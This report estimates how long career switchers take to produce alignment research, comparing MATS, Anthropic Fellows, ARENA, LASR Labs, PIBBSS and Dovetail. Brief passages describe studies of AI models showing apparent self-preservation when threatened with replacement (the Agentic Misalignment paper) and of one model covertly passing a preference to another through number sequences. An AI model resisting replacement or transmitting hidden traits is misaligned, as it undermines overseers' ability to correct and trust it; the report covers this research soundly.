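At 40 hours a week, the basics and two to four weeks of mini-projects take 280 to 360 hours, or seven to nine weeks. An engineer who studies for ten hours a week after work would need 28 to 36 weeks. With full-time study, it takes 23 to 25 weeks to get from the first tutorial to the end of the research phase, including the 16 weeks of the stream. That total slightly overstates the work because the exploration phase also includes mini-projects.

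This sequence comes from Nanda's experience with his own fellows and has no comparison group, so a physicist who spent three months on the basics might do just as well. But Nanda's warning about academics is plausible. He often sees them read papers for months before writing any code, which delays the work they would learn from fastest.

Language models may have shortened the sequence already. Nanda wrote in September 2025 that his fellows from six months earlier were strikingly better than those from a year earlier, and he attributed much of the difference to better models for coding. Better applicants could also explain it. In July 2025, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that models were poor at expert work but good at junior-level work, and so lowered the barrier to entering a field. Models have improved a lot since then, so a beginner who starts now may need fewer hours than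 one did in 2025.

### Fast skills, slow skills and the mentor's taste

People improve at a skill by trying it and finding out how they did, so they learn fastest when feedback comes quickly. Nanda sorts research skills by how long feedback takes, and the sequence follows that order. The last column of the table is illustrative and shows how many attempts would fit into a 12-week research phase.

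| Delay before feedback | Skills | Attempts in 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging an experiment; interpreting one result | 240, at one every two hours |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results | 30, at one every two days |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding when to abandon a project; recognising a bad idea before trying it | 6, at one every two weeks |
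| Months | Coming up with good research ideas | 1, at one every three months |

A fellow can become good at debugging in 12 weeks because there are hundreds of chances to practise, but a single attempt at choosing a research problem is not enough to become good at it. The skills in the bottom two rows make up most of research taste, and a newcomer who had to acquire them before starting would need years.

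Nanda makes up for fellows' lack of research taste with his own. He argues that taste takes a long time to acquire but very little time to use, so a mentor can supply it in a short meeting. A pair of fellows may spend a week on an experiment before noticing that a less interesting explanation fits the results equally well. An experienced researcher might see this in five minutes and suggest a better test. Nanda also presses fellows to give up on failing projects, which he considers one of the most valuable things he does for them.

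Over 12 weeks, each pair has 18 hours of meetings with Nanda and does 960 hours of its own work, so his share of the total is less than 2%. Meetings with four pairs take six hours of his week, which helps to explain how he can supervise eight people alongside a full-time job.

Fellows can also use the meetings to develop their own research taste. Nanda suggests that before a meeting they write down what they expect the mentor to say, then compare it with what the mentor says. They can also score a list of research ideas out of ten, ask the mentor to do the same, and discuss the largest differences. This gives them feedback within a week instead of after a three-month project. But the mentor may be wrong, and a fellow who learns to predict one researcher's judgments also learns that researcher's mistakes.

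The stream's results fit the theory but don't prove it. Nanda looks for good taste in the application task, so some fellows must arrive with a fair amount of it. He has not compared similar people with and without a mentor.

### Fields with slower experiments

Mechanistic interpretability suits this approach unusually well. Nanda advises beginners to make a new plot every few minutes if the experiments allow it, and to change approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. In an 80-hour sprint, a pair could run 160 half-hour experiments one after another, but only five if each required two working days of training. They could train several models at once, but would still have to wait for the results before deciding what to try next.

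In such a field, debugging and interpreting results would no longer be fast skills. Newcomers would get far fewer chances to practise the skills Nanda wants them to learn first, and a mentor would learn much less about them from a two-week sprint. He tells beginners to avoid projects that need a lot of computing power even within mechanistic interpretability, so his timetable doesn't cover all of his own field.

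Experiments are equally quick in some other kinds of alignment research, such as studying how finished models respond to different prompts, where results can arrive in minutes. One of Nanda's projects, on apparent self-preservation in leading models, needed only simple prompting. The timetable probably transfers to work like this with few changes. It is much less likely to transfer to research on new training methods, where each idea needs a training run, or to studies with human participants, whom the researcher has to recruit.

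Slower experiments should lengthen calendar time more than working time, since a fellow can read or write while a model trains. They may also change which newcomers have an advantage. Nanda warns that his curriculum prepares people for independent research and often for academic labs, but that most industry labs expect much stronger engineering. Their researchers work in large codebases shared with hundreds of colleagues, and the skills this takes are far slower to learn than the basics of interpretability. A former software engineer may already have them, while a physicist who has only written short analysis scripts probably doesn't.

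## The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellows do most of their work outside the company's internal systems, using open-source models and public interfaces, so newcomers can run experiments without first learning a large internal codebase. The programme began in March 2025 and has had three formats, so Anthropic's overall figures combine results from fellows who had between two and six months to produce research.

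### Three formats in two years

In December 2024, Anthropic announced a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. It was mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety, and Anthropic was equally interested in people new to the field and those who already knew it. The selection criteria included previous research experience, for instance in machine learning, but candidates didn't have to meet every criterion, so the pilot could take both career switchers and experienced researchers.

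Anthropic cut the programme to about two months for the October 2025 cohort, with a four-month extension for fellows whose collaboration was going well. It advertised four months for the May and July 2026 cohorts, again with a possible extension.

| Cohort | Application deadline | Start | Length | Weekly stipend | Research budget per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 20 January 2025 | mid-March 2025 | 6 months | $2,100 | about $10,000 |
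| Autumn 2025 | 17 August 2025 | mid to late October 2025 | about 2 months, possibly 4 more | $2,100 | not specified |
| Summer 2026 | 12 January 2026 | May or July 2026 | 4 months, possibly more | $3,850 | about $15,000 |

The research budget is about $60,000 per fellow in both the pilot and the four-month format, so recent fellows have as much money for experiments as the first ones but two months less to spend it. They may also have waited longer to begin. The pilot started eight weeks after its application deadline, while people who applied by 12 January 2026 started between four and six months later.

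The two-month format left little time to produce a paper. Fellows spent the first week choosing projects and mentors. Anthropic planned to decide on extensions in mid-December, so fellows had about seven weeks to show that their project deserved one. Extended fellowships ran until mid or late April 2026, two to three weeks before the NeurIPS deadline. A fellow who met that deadline would have had a decision on 24 September, about 11 months after starting and 13 months after the application deadline.

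### Projects and supervision

Anthropic's mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. In the autumn 2025 round, this took several discussion sessions and follow-up conversations. During the pilot, fellows had weekly research meetings with Anthropic's researchers and could message them in between. As in many MATS streams, fellows can publish a first paper without having learned to find a good problem, because the mentors supply the ideas.

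In the year before the pilot, Anthropic's researchers completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and many of these projects appeared at top venues. The mentors already knew something about which projects an outsider could finish in a few months, so a new programme elsewhere might be slower, even with equally good fellows.

The admissions process for autumn 2025 took about eight hours for those who completed it. Candidates sat a 90-minute Python programming test and a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning. Those who reached the last stage had a 15-minute research discussion and did a five-hour research project, followed by a half-hour review. A software engineer with no research background could do well in the first two stages, but a mathematician who rarely programs would probably struggle to pass them.

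Anthropic has also relaxed its goal for fellows. It wanted every pilot fellow to write a first-author or co-first-author paper by the end of the six months. Since autumn 2025, it has asked for a public output, such as a paper submission, so a fellow could now meet the goal by releasing a useful tool without a paper.

### From over 80% to over 65%

Anthropic has published several figures for how many fellows produce research, each covering a different group or kind of output. The earliest, 80%, dates from 11 December 2025, when Anthropic gave results for its first cohort on X, as Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025) reported. Adverts for later cohorts repeated the figure with new wording. A University of Chicago listing, which closely follows those adverts, attributes it to "one of our earlier cohorts".

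| Where the figure appeared | Fellows covered | Research output | Employment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post on X, December 2025 | First cohort | 80% published papers | 40% hired full-time |
| Adverts for the 2026 cohorts | "Previous cohorts" | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| University of Chicago listing | "One of our earlier cohorts" | Over 80% produced papers | None given |
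| Current announcement | Over 200 fellows since early 2025 | Over 65% published work | Over 35% of past cohorts joined to work on AI safety |

The first three rows probably report the same result. When Anthropic was advertising for the May and July 2026 cohorts, the October 2025 cohort was less than three months old, so few other people in the "previous cohorts" can have finished papers. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026), published six months after the post on X, also attributed the figure to the first cohort. Anyone who read only the 2026 adverts could easily have mistaken the figure for the programme's long-run average.

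The December 2025 version is the most useful for estimating ramp-up time because it has a date. The first cohort was due to start in mid-March, so about 80% of its members had a paper within nine months, and the median time to a first paper was less than that. In the summer 2025 MATS cohort, 59% had a publication after 11 months. This comparison can't show that Anthropic's programme teaches people faster, because the two programmes chose different people and Anthropic's fellows had six months of full-time research by default, whereas MATS fellows had to win an extension to get that long.

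The current figure has no such time limit. Anthropic says that more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65% have published work from their fellowship. Treating these as exactly 200 people and 65% gives 130 fellows with published work and 70 without. Excluding the pilot barely changes the rate. If 13 of 15 pilot fellows published, the rate for the other 185 would be 63%.

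Some of the 70 may not have finished yet. The July 2026 fellows will be at work until November, and Rumage reported that the next cohort would begin in late September or October. If the 200 include 38 current fellows who have published nothing yet, then 130 of the other 162 have published, or 80%. Unfinished fellowships would then explain the whole difference. But Anthropic doesn't say whether its percentage includes current fellows, and if it doesn't include them, the difference needs another explanation.

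The programme has also grown very quickly. For the pilot, Anthropic named 14 possible mentors for 10 to 15 places, or about one per fellow. In its 2026 advert, it lists 15 and says there are others, so it isn't clear whether later fellows have had less supervision. Later cohorts may have had weaker candidates, although more people may have applied once the programme was well known, which would tend to raise their quality.

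Newer projects may also lead to fewer publications. By June 2026, according to Rumage, the programme had separate workstreams for AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Fellows on one security project built and published work on AI agents that found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts (programs that hold and transfer money). Other security researchers might have to wait to publish until somebody fixes the flaws they found. A fellow who speeds up model training might produce code that is valuable to Anthropic but never becomes a paper.

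Anthropic may also have changed how it counts. A fellow can "produce" a paper without publishing it, so the newer measure could be stricter. It could also be looser, since "published work" may include blog posts and software, and one of Anthropic's examples is an open-source tool.

Finally, the 80% figure is imprecise because the cohort is so small. In a group of 15, each person accounts for almost seven percentage points. If every fellow independently had a 65% chance of publishing, more than 80% of a group of 15 would still publish about 6% of the time. Fellows often share papers, which makes very high and very low rates more likely than if their chances were independent.

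Anthropic hasn't broken the 65% down by cohort or workstream, so there is no good way to choose among these explanations. Knowing how many members of each cohort published within nine months of starting would settle much of the question. Without that information, the drop from 80% to 65% is not evidence that newcomers now take longer.

### Offers and hires

The 40% in the adverts is the share of fellows who received an offer, while the 35% in the current announcement is the share who joined Anthropic, so the two figures don't necessarily show a fall in employment. If 40% of fellows receive offers and seven in eight accept, 35% join. The 35% also counts only fellows who joined to work on AI safety, so it may leave out those who took other jobs at the company.

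On the other hand, the hiring rate may really have fallen. Rumage wrote that between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received offers. This could mean that the rate varied between cohorts or workstreams, or that Anthropic only wanted to give a rough range.

Hiring can affect publication rates too. A fellow who joins Anthropic may finish the paper with better resources, or move to a new project and leave it unfinished. Neither employment figure shows how many of those hired were career switchers.

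### Three papers by early fellows

Anthropic often illustrates the programme with three early projects, all of which appeared in 2025. Their author lists give some idea of who was producing papers.

| Project | Fellows | Position among the authors | Dated output | Time since mid-March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal learning | Alex Cloud, Minh Le | First two of eight, in random order | Preprint, 20 July 2025 | 18 weeks |
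| Circuit tracing | Michael Hanna, Mateusz Piotrowski | First two of four | Workshop paper, 9 November 2025 | 34 weeks |
| Agentic misalignment | Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright, Caleb Larson | First three of eight | Preprint, 2025 | 41 weeks at most |

The last column assumes that the fellows began with the pilot. This is safe for the first two projects, since the October cohort hadn't started when the subliminal learning preprint came out and had been running for only about three weeks on 9 November.

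#### Subliminal learning

In the subliminal learning project, one model passed a preference for owls to another through sequences of numbers. To make sure that the numbers' own associations didn't convey this preference, the researchers removed numbers with strong associations, such as 666 and 911. They also chose owls over eagles, their original idea, because owls had fewer associations. Le explained these choices in Get the Check Pod's *Inside the Viral Subliminal Learning AI Paper with author Minh Le*. The fellows didn't have to build a model for the basic experiment. They could generate numbers with an existing model, filter them, train a copy of the model on them and ask the copy about its favourite animal.

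The preprint is dated 20 July 2025, according to Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga*, exactly six months after the pilot's application deadline. At 40 hours a week, a fellow would have worked about 720 hours in the 18 weeks from mid-March. The preprint came out eight weeks before the pilot was due to end, but a few days after a four-month fellowship with the same start would have finished. *Nature* published a revised version in 2026, as Nature Asia reported, so peer-reviewed publication took at least nine months from the start of the pilot.

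Cloud and Le contributed equally, and Cloud is listed first only because they ordered their names at random, according to a post by Le (username mle) on the forum LessWrong. Their six co-authors included two of their mentors, Samuel Marks and Owain Evans, both experienced researchers.

Cloud was not a career switcher in the sense used here. He has a doctorate in statistics and did applied research in reinforcement learning, which trains models through rewards, at Riot Games and Amazon, according to MATS's *Alex Cloud*. He had also worked on gradient routing, a safety technique that confines what a model learns to chosen parts of it. By the summer the preprint came out, he was helping to mentor a MATS project. Le, who has since joined Anthropic full-time, was an independent researcher before the fellowship. That description could fit a former software engineer who had been studying alignment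 for a year, or someone with much more research experience.

#### Circuit tracing

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library for finding circuits, the chains of internal features that lead a model to an output. Researchers previously needed several libraries to find, display and check these circuits. Combining the libraries takes a lot of programming as well as knowledge of interpretability, so an experienced engineer might contribute early to this kind of project.

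Hanna and Piotrowski share an asterisk, which usually indicates equal contribution. The other two authors are their mentors, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen. The 34 weeks in the table are an upper limit on how long the fellows took to build something useful, because the workshop paper's date includes time for writing and review, and Anthropic also released the library separately.

Hanna listed the University of Amsterdam's institute for logic, language and computation as his affiliation, so he was probably an academic who already worked on language models. Piotrowski listed Anthropic, which shows where he was working by November 2025 but not what he did before the fellowship, so he isn't a clear example of a career switcher.

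#### Agentic misalignment

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave each model harmless business goals in a simulated company, then either threatened to replace the model or changed the company's direction to conflict with those goals. This required carefully written scenarios and many runs of existing models, but no model training, so a newcomer could get results quickly.

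It's harder to say when the work began. Anthropic presents the study by Lynch and colleagues as the work of its fellows, but MATS lists it among its own publications and names Lynch, Wright and Larson as MATS fellows. Time at MATS may have given them a head start on the pilot, or they may have begun the study there. In either case, counting from mid-March would understate how long they took. The two programmes' publication totals also shouldn't be added together, since both can claim this paper.

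Even with MATS experience, one of the three could have been a career switcher. Someone who left a software job for MATS in January 2025 could still have been fairly new to research when the paper appeared, but they would have been better prepared than someone who came to Anthropic directly from a software job.

Of the seven fellows, Cloud was not a switcher and Hanna probably wasn't. It is unclear whether the other five were. Anthropic also chose these projects to advertise its programme, so the typical fellow probably took longer or produced something less noticeable. The subliminal learning paper shows that two fellows, one of them already experienced in safety research, could produce an important result in about four months, but it would be a mistake to expect the same of a physicist who had just learned to train a neural network.

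### Physicists and mathematicians without a count

Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a doctorate, machine-learning experience or published papers, and that it has had successful fellows from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity. This is good evidence that people from these fields can succeed in the programme, but it doesn't show how many have. Anthropic hasn't published the number of fellows from each background or the publication rate for any of these groups.

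The overall publication rate puts only loose limits on the rate for career switchers. If 100 of the 200 fellows were switchers, at least 30 of them must have published, since only 70 fellows have published nothing, but all 100 might have. Their publication rate could therefore be anything from 30% to 100%. If only 70 fellows were switchers, it could even be zero, though Anthropic's statement about successful fellows makes that very unlikely. The possible range depends heavily on the number of switchers, which is missing.

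The mix of fellows may also have changed since the pilot. Anthropic originally aimed the programme at mid-career professionals, but the careers office at USC Viterbi, an engineering school, recommends the January 2027 cohort to recent graduates and students about to graduate. If many of them join, the fellows' average age and experience will fall, and a change in the publication rate could reflect this rather than how fast switchers learn.

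A newer Anthropic programme recruits scientists for different work. It is for people with a doctorate and professional experience in fields such as mathematics, physics and the life sciences, and pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*. In a pilot earlier in 2026, more than 20 people built datasets and tests of scientific reasoning, which Anthropic now uses to train and evaluate Claude. These fellows can start from expertise they already have. For example, a physicist who writes a good test of whether Claude can plan an experiment may not need to learn how to do alignment research.

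## Software engineers in ARENA and LASR Labs

Two London programmes separate learning the tools of alignment research from writing a paper, whereas fellows at MATS or Anthropic have to do both in the same few months. ARENA (Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a four- to five-week course that teaches machine learning to people entering AI safety, and its participants don't have to publish anything. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) looks for people who already have some machine-learning experience and puts them in teams of three or four, which have 13 weeks to write a paper. Software engineers take part in both programmes, but neither organisation reports separate results for them.

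### Five weeks of exercises

The eighth ARENA course ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026. Its first week was optional and covered the basics of neural networks and PyTorch, a library for building them. Participants then spent a week on the inner workings of language models, a week on reinforcement learning and a week on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. On most days they worked through programming exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants on hand. They spent the last week on a small research project, and ARENA recommends using it to reproduce the results of a published paper.

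ARENA applicants need to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. After the 8 March deadline, they took a coding test and had an interview, and ARENA sent its decisions on 15 April. The course ended almost 16 weeks after the application deadline. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but offers no stipend, so an engineer might take five weeks of unpaid leave rather than resign.

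ARENA also says that it isn't a true entry-level programme, and many of its participants have relevant experience when they arrive.

| Course | Applications | Participants | Over a year as a software engineer | Doctorate held or in progress | Already in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 (September–October 2025) | about 280 | 27 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | about 370 | 29 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
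| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 571 | 26 | 4 | 12 | 8 |

Only one participant in ARENA's eighth course was working as a software engineer when they joined. ARENA describes its earlier courses as weighted towards mid-career engineers, whereas the eighth drew on academics from fields such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Some participants know one part of the material very well. Alex Modell of Imperial College, for example, was both a participant in the sixth course and one of its three speakers on interpretability.

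### Which engineering skills carry over

The week on evaluations is probably the part of the course closest to ordinary software work. A simple evaluation is a program that sends a model hundreds of questions, records the answers, retries when the connection fails and calculates a score. If the model can act as an agent, the program also has to give it tools and a safe place to run code. Someone who has built web services has done similar work. Participants in the eighth course estimated that this material would have taken them 1.3 weeks to learn on their own, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. Most of them weren't engineers, so the gap could be wider for engineers.

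Software engineers' debugging skills only partly carry over to training models. A mistake in ordinary software often causes a crash or a failed test, but a training run with a mistake in it can finish normally and produce a plausible result. For example, if some of the test questions slip into the training data, the code still runs and the score rises. An engineer new to training models has to learn different checks, such as seeing whether the model can memorise ten examples, comparing it with a trivial baseline, and repeating the run with different random seeds.

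Participants practise this by building models themselves. They write a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and two kinds of reinforcement-learning agent. A DQN agent learns to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring, while a PPO agent shifts its behaviour in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected.

The course seems weaker on experimental design. Some participants in the eighth course wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including how to choose baselines and judge statistical significance. An engineer may never have needed these skills. For example, if one model answers 62 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 55, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +21 percentage points, treating the two sets of answers as independent. The first model may therefore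 be no better than the second, and whoever designs the experiment has to notice that it needs more questions.

Participants also learn to read papers by reproducing them. One set of exercises follows a study of how a language model identifies the indirect object of a sentence, the person who receives something. Turning the written method into working code quickly exposes misunderstandings. Participants could apply the same method to another behaviour in their final project, but a week is short for that, and several wanted longer.

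Experience with large systems is probably the least useful engineering skill at this stage, because the exercises are small. It matters more at the industry labs, where researchers share large codebases, as Nanda warned.

### Confidence before and after

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills out of ten before the first day and again on the last.

| Skill | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
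| PyTorch | 5.1 → 7.1 | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |

The gains were larger for specific tasks. In the eighth course, average confidence in building a DQN agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9, and in building a PPO agent from 2.9 to 7.6. These questions are also easier to answer accurately, because participants had just built such agents and knew how much help they had needed.

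The ratings still measure confidence rather than skill, and participants may judge themselves by a different standard as they learn. Some in the sixth course said they realised only during it how much they hadn't known. Their first ratings were therefore too high, and the table understates what they learned. In the eighth course, a significant minority thought they had underrated themselves at the start, which would make the gains look too large, and only two thought they had overrated themselves. ARENA tests applicants' coding but measures participants' progress through surveys. It could largely avoid the problem by setting the same practical task at the beginning and the end, such as building a DQN agent without help.

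Participants in these three courses also estimated that learning all the material alone would have taken them nine to eleven weeks, compared with the four they spent on it at ARENA. These were guesses, since they hadn't tried learning it alone. Some participants in the eighth course had also finished only about half of the interpretability material, so even an accurate guess might not cover everything ARENA planned to teach.

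### What participants did next

On the last day of the eighth course, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, eight were applying, five planned to apply, and one intended to work in a neighbouring field. ARENA calls the two hiring processes that arose from attending the course "counterfactual placements", which is premature because either candidate could still have been rejected.

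Results were similar at the end of the earlier courses. ARENA reports that four of the 27 people in the sixth course had confirmed offers to start or continue full-time safety work, and that four of the 29 in the seventh were in a hiring process, one of them as a direct result of the course.

ARENA last surveys participants on the final day of the course, so its surveys can't show what they were doing six months later or how many had published. ARENA names some places its alumni have gone, including MATS, LASR Labs and engineering jobs at the UK's AI Security Institute, but doesn't say how many went to each. The only ramp-up time we can work out from its dates is therefore five weeks, from the first day to a small practice project.

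### Accounts from participants

ARENA quotes its participants anonymously and without their occupations, and LASR Labs doesn't quote any in its application notices, so neither programme lets readers follow a named engineer from a software job to a paper. The remarks below are illustrations, and the people who made them may not have been engineers.

In June 2026, one participant described the day they built GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch as months of learning in a few hours. Another was less impressed by the speed and valued the course mainly for the structure and motivation to do the work at all. In February 2026, a participant in the seventh course wrote, "I don't think I would have succeeded remotely."

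The clearest case of someone with a software background is the oldest participant in ARENA's sixth course, in autumn 2025. This person was 53 and had worked in software development, management consulting and academia. ARENA reports that they enjoyed the course and were about as satisfied with their progress as the youngest participant, an 18-year-old student. ARENA doesn't say whether either went on to do research.

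It would be at least as informative to hear from an engineer who finished the course, spent six months applying for research posts and then returned to ordinary software work. A survey taken on the last day of the course is too early to include such an account. One of the 27 people who began the eighth course left partway through, and ARENA gives no reason.

### One paper per team

The next LASR Labs programme runs from 11 January to 9 April 2027. In the first week, participants study a handful of possible projects, and LASR Labs then groups them into teams based on their preferences. Each team has the remaining 12 weeks to write and submit its paper under an experienced supervisor. LASR Labs pays each participant £15,000 for living expenses, up from £11,000 in the previous round, and also covers flights, food and an office.

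LASR Labs asks for machine-learning engineering experience and strong quantitative skills, but has no fixed requirements beyond that. Past participants include undergraduates, engineers with ten years at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked directly on AI safety research. LASR Labs doesn't say how many of each took part. An engineer who has never trained a model would probably struggle to get in, but a course like ARENA could provide that experience.

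LASR Labs reports results by paper rather than by person:

| Cohort | Papers or groups | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 groups | 4, at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR |
| 2024 | 5 papers | 5, at NeurIPS workshops |
| Spring 2025 | not stated | 50%, at NeurIPS |
| Summer 2025 and winter 2026 | not stated | no rate given |

The 50% figure may rest on as few as four papers. LASR Labs mentions three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025, including one chosen for an oral presentation. If all three came from the spring 2025 cohort, that cohort wrote six papers. But a 2024 team could have expanded its workshop paper and submitted it to the main conference a year later, in which case spring 2025 might account for two acceptances out of four. Nawab (2026), in *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*, attributes the oral presentation to the spring 2025 cohort, but LASR Labs doesn't clearly identify the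 cohort in its notice. One more rejection would have lowered the rate by 17 to 25 percentage points.

LASR Labs also says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it doesn't say how soon or how many people it counted. Riggs and Robertson (2025) gave the same figure in *LASR Labs* that September, and it still appears in the notice for winter 2027, although further cohorts have finished since. The figure doesn't measure research jobs either, because the employers include the EU AI Act office and Coefficient Giving, a funder.

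### From the first day to acceptance

*A is for Absorption*, one of the five papers from summer 2024, deals with sparse autoencoders, the interpretability tools that Adam Karvonen also worked on at MATS. LASR Labs lists the paper without the date of the preprint or of the programme's first day, but it was accepted to a workshop at NeurIPS, which takes place in December. If the team started at the beginning of June, the paper was accepted within about six months, or sooner if the team started later.

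The path to a main-conference paper takes longer. Riggs and Robertson give the dates for the winter 2026 cohort, whose teams could aim for NeurIPS:

| Step | Date | Weeks from first day |
|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | 10 October 2025 | −13 |
| First day | 12 January 2026 | 0 |
| Last day | 10 April 2026 | 13 |
| NeurIPS papers due | 6 May 2026 | 16 |
| NeurIPS decisions | 24 September 2026 | 36 |

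A team that followed this timetable and had its paper accepted got the decision a little over eight months after starting and eleven and a half months after the application deadline. It could have posted a preprint in April, within three months of starting. LASR Labs has not said how many winter teams did either. Its latest application round closed on 20 September, four days before the NeurIPS decisions.

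### How a team gets there sooner

Suppose a paper needs 30 weeks of one person's work. Six of those weeks go to steps that must be done in order, such as settling on a hypothesis and interpreting the final result, and the other 24 can be divided among several people. Four people could do the divisible work in six weeks and finish the paper in 12, which is the time LASR Labs allows after week 0. A team of eight would save only three more weeks, even with no time lost to coordination.

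Working in a team also reduces how much each member has to learn before starting. An engineer can write the code that runs the experiments while a physicist handles the statistics and a doctoral student who has published before drafts the paper. If each had to learn all three jobs, the preparation could take longer than the project.

For the same reason, a joint paper doesn't show that any one team member could have produced it alone. The engineer in this example may still be unable to design an experiment or place a result in the literature. If the 2024 teams had three or four members each, 15 to 20 people produced five papers. Each of them could have co-authored a workshop paper, but the cohort produced only one paper for every three or four people. A funder who wants to know how many projects new researchers can run should use the number of papers per person. LASR Labs publishes nothing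 on who did what within a team.

Like Nanda's fellows, the teams can also draw on their supervisor's research taste. LASR Labs says that learning to recognise promising projects often takes many years, so the one week it spends on comparing them can only be an introduction.

### Taking both programmes in turn

An engineer could have taken ARENA's seventh course, which began on 5 January 2026, and then applied by 30 March to the LASR Labs programme that runs from 20 July to 16 October. The two programmes involve 18 weeks of full-time work spread over almost 41 weeks, with a 23-week gap between them. The engineer could have used the gap to earn money or do a small project of their own.

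If the team submitted its paper to ICLR by 25 September, three weeks before the end of the programme, it will get a decision on 16 December, just over 11 months after the first day of ARENA and 14 months after ARENA's application deadline. A team that needs all 13 weeks would have to wait for ICML's decisions in May 2027, almost 16 months after ARENA began. An engineer who had already trained models at work could have skipped ARENA and applied directly to LASR Labs, and would then get the May decision about nine and a half months after starting at LASR Labs.

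## Physicists and mathematicians in theory-oriented fellowships

A LASR Labs team can divide an experiment among four people and have something to report after 13 weeks, even if the result is disappointing. Theoretical work is harder to divide, and months of it may produce nothing worth writing up. Two programmes give some idea of how long it takes. The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship recruits from other sciences and is run by a research organisation now called Principles of Intelligence. Dovetail is a small group that works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals.

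### Twelve fellows at PIBBSS

PIBBSS pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and dynamical systems, typically at doctoral level or above, with mentors in AI safety. According to PIBBSS's *Retrospective*, the 2024 round ran in London from June to September, with regular progress reports and a closing symposium. Later rounds are about as long. The organisation, now called PrincInt, offered $4,000 a month plus housing support for three months in summer 2026, and the first PIBBSS winter fellowship will run in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

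The retrospective on the 2024 round lists what all 12 fellows produced:

| Most advanced output | Fellows |
|---|---|
| Full paper | 1 |
| Extended abstract accepted at a conference | 1 |
| Forum post or published work in progress | 3 |
| Presentation, in one case with a project website | 6 |
| Background research for later journalism | 1 |

PIBBSS posted this list around December 2024, judging by the index on the AI Alignment Forum's *PIBBSS* page. Two of the 12 fellows therefore had a paper or an accepted abstract about six months after the first day. Linear interpolation between the MATS cohorts observed at four and eleven months gives a publication rate of 27% at six months, or about three people in 12. The difference is far too small to show that PIBBSS fellows are slower. Several of them were also running experiments on language models, so the group doesn't represent pure theory.

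The full paper came from Magdalena Wache, who worked on factored space models, a way of describing cause and effect at different levels of detail. She worked out the mathematical foundations of an existing idea, known as "finite factored sets". PIBBSS also says the work was more complete in 2024 than in 2023 because the fellows were more senior. A recent mathematics graduate would probably take longer.

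### Dovetail's first fellows

Alex Altair, who leads Dovetail, advertised its first fellowship in September 2024. Fourteen people applied. He rejected some because their mathematics was too weak and others because they were too advanced for him to help. He accepted three, who joined a fellow who had come from a project he led at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme.

According to Dovetail, the four fellows were due to present their projects in February 2025. Alfred Harwood was studying whether agent-like behaviour generalises, and Dalcy Ku was studying the structure that a selection process produces in the systems it selects. Daniel C was studying the building blocks of ontologies, the concepts with which a system divides up the world. José Pedro Faustino was working on the internal model principle, a result from control theory about when a controller must contain a model of what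 it controls. Dovetail reported that Harwood had a doctorate in physics, Ku was an undergraduate and Daniel C was taking a master's degree in applied mathematics.

After three months, none of the four projects had led to a paper. In his retrospective for Dovetail, Altair lists four explainers of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. He had seen the same thing at AI Safety Camp, where participants spent most of the three months learning the background material.

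Over three months, the Dovetail fellows worked about half the hours of a 12-week MATS main phase. Altair paid them $25 an hour and had spent about $24,000 on their pay by mid-February. That comes to about 960 hours, or 240 per person, which is six full-time weeks. Part-time work therefore explains some of the apparent slowness of theory at Dovetail.

Altair extended the fellowship by four months (three, according to a footnote on his budget) and thought results were much more likely by the end of the extension. After paying the fellows and spending about $3,800 on a website, illustrations and other services, he had about $32,000 of his $60,000 grant left. If he spent all of it on the same four people, each could work another 320 hours, for a total of 560. After seven months, they would still have worked fewer hours than Nanda's fellows do before their extension begins.

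By September 2025, when the extension should have been over, Dovetail was telling applicants that its questions seemed to take more than ten weeks to produce results. It estimated that newcomers took about six weeks to learn enough concepts to see how they relate to the research problems. That would leave about four weeks for research in a ten-week fellowship, compared with about 46 for those who stayed a full year.

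### The second cohort

Dovetail's next fellows started in November 2025, on pay equivalent to £36,000 a year. Altair now led the group with Harwood, who had entered the field through AI Safety Camp less than two years earlier. They offered two to five meetings a week, more contact than most MATS fellows have with their mentors. In the first round, Altair had let everyone choose a different project and then struggled to follow all four.

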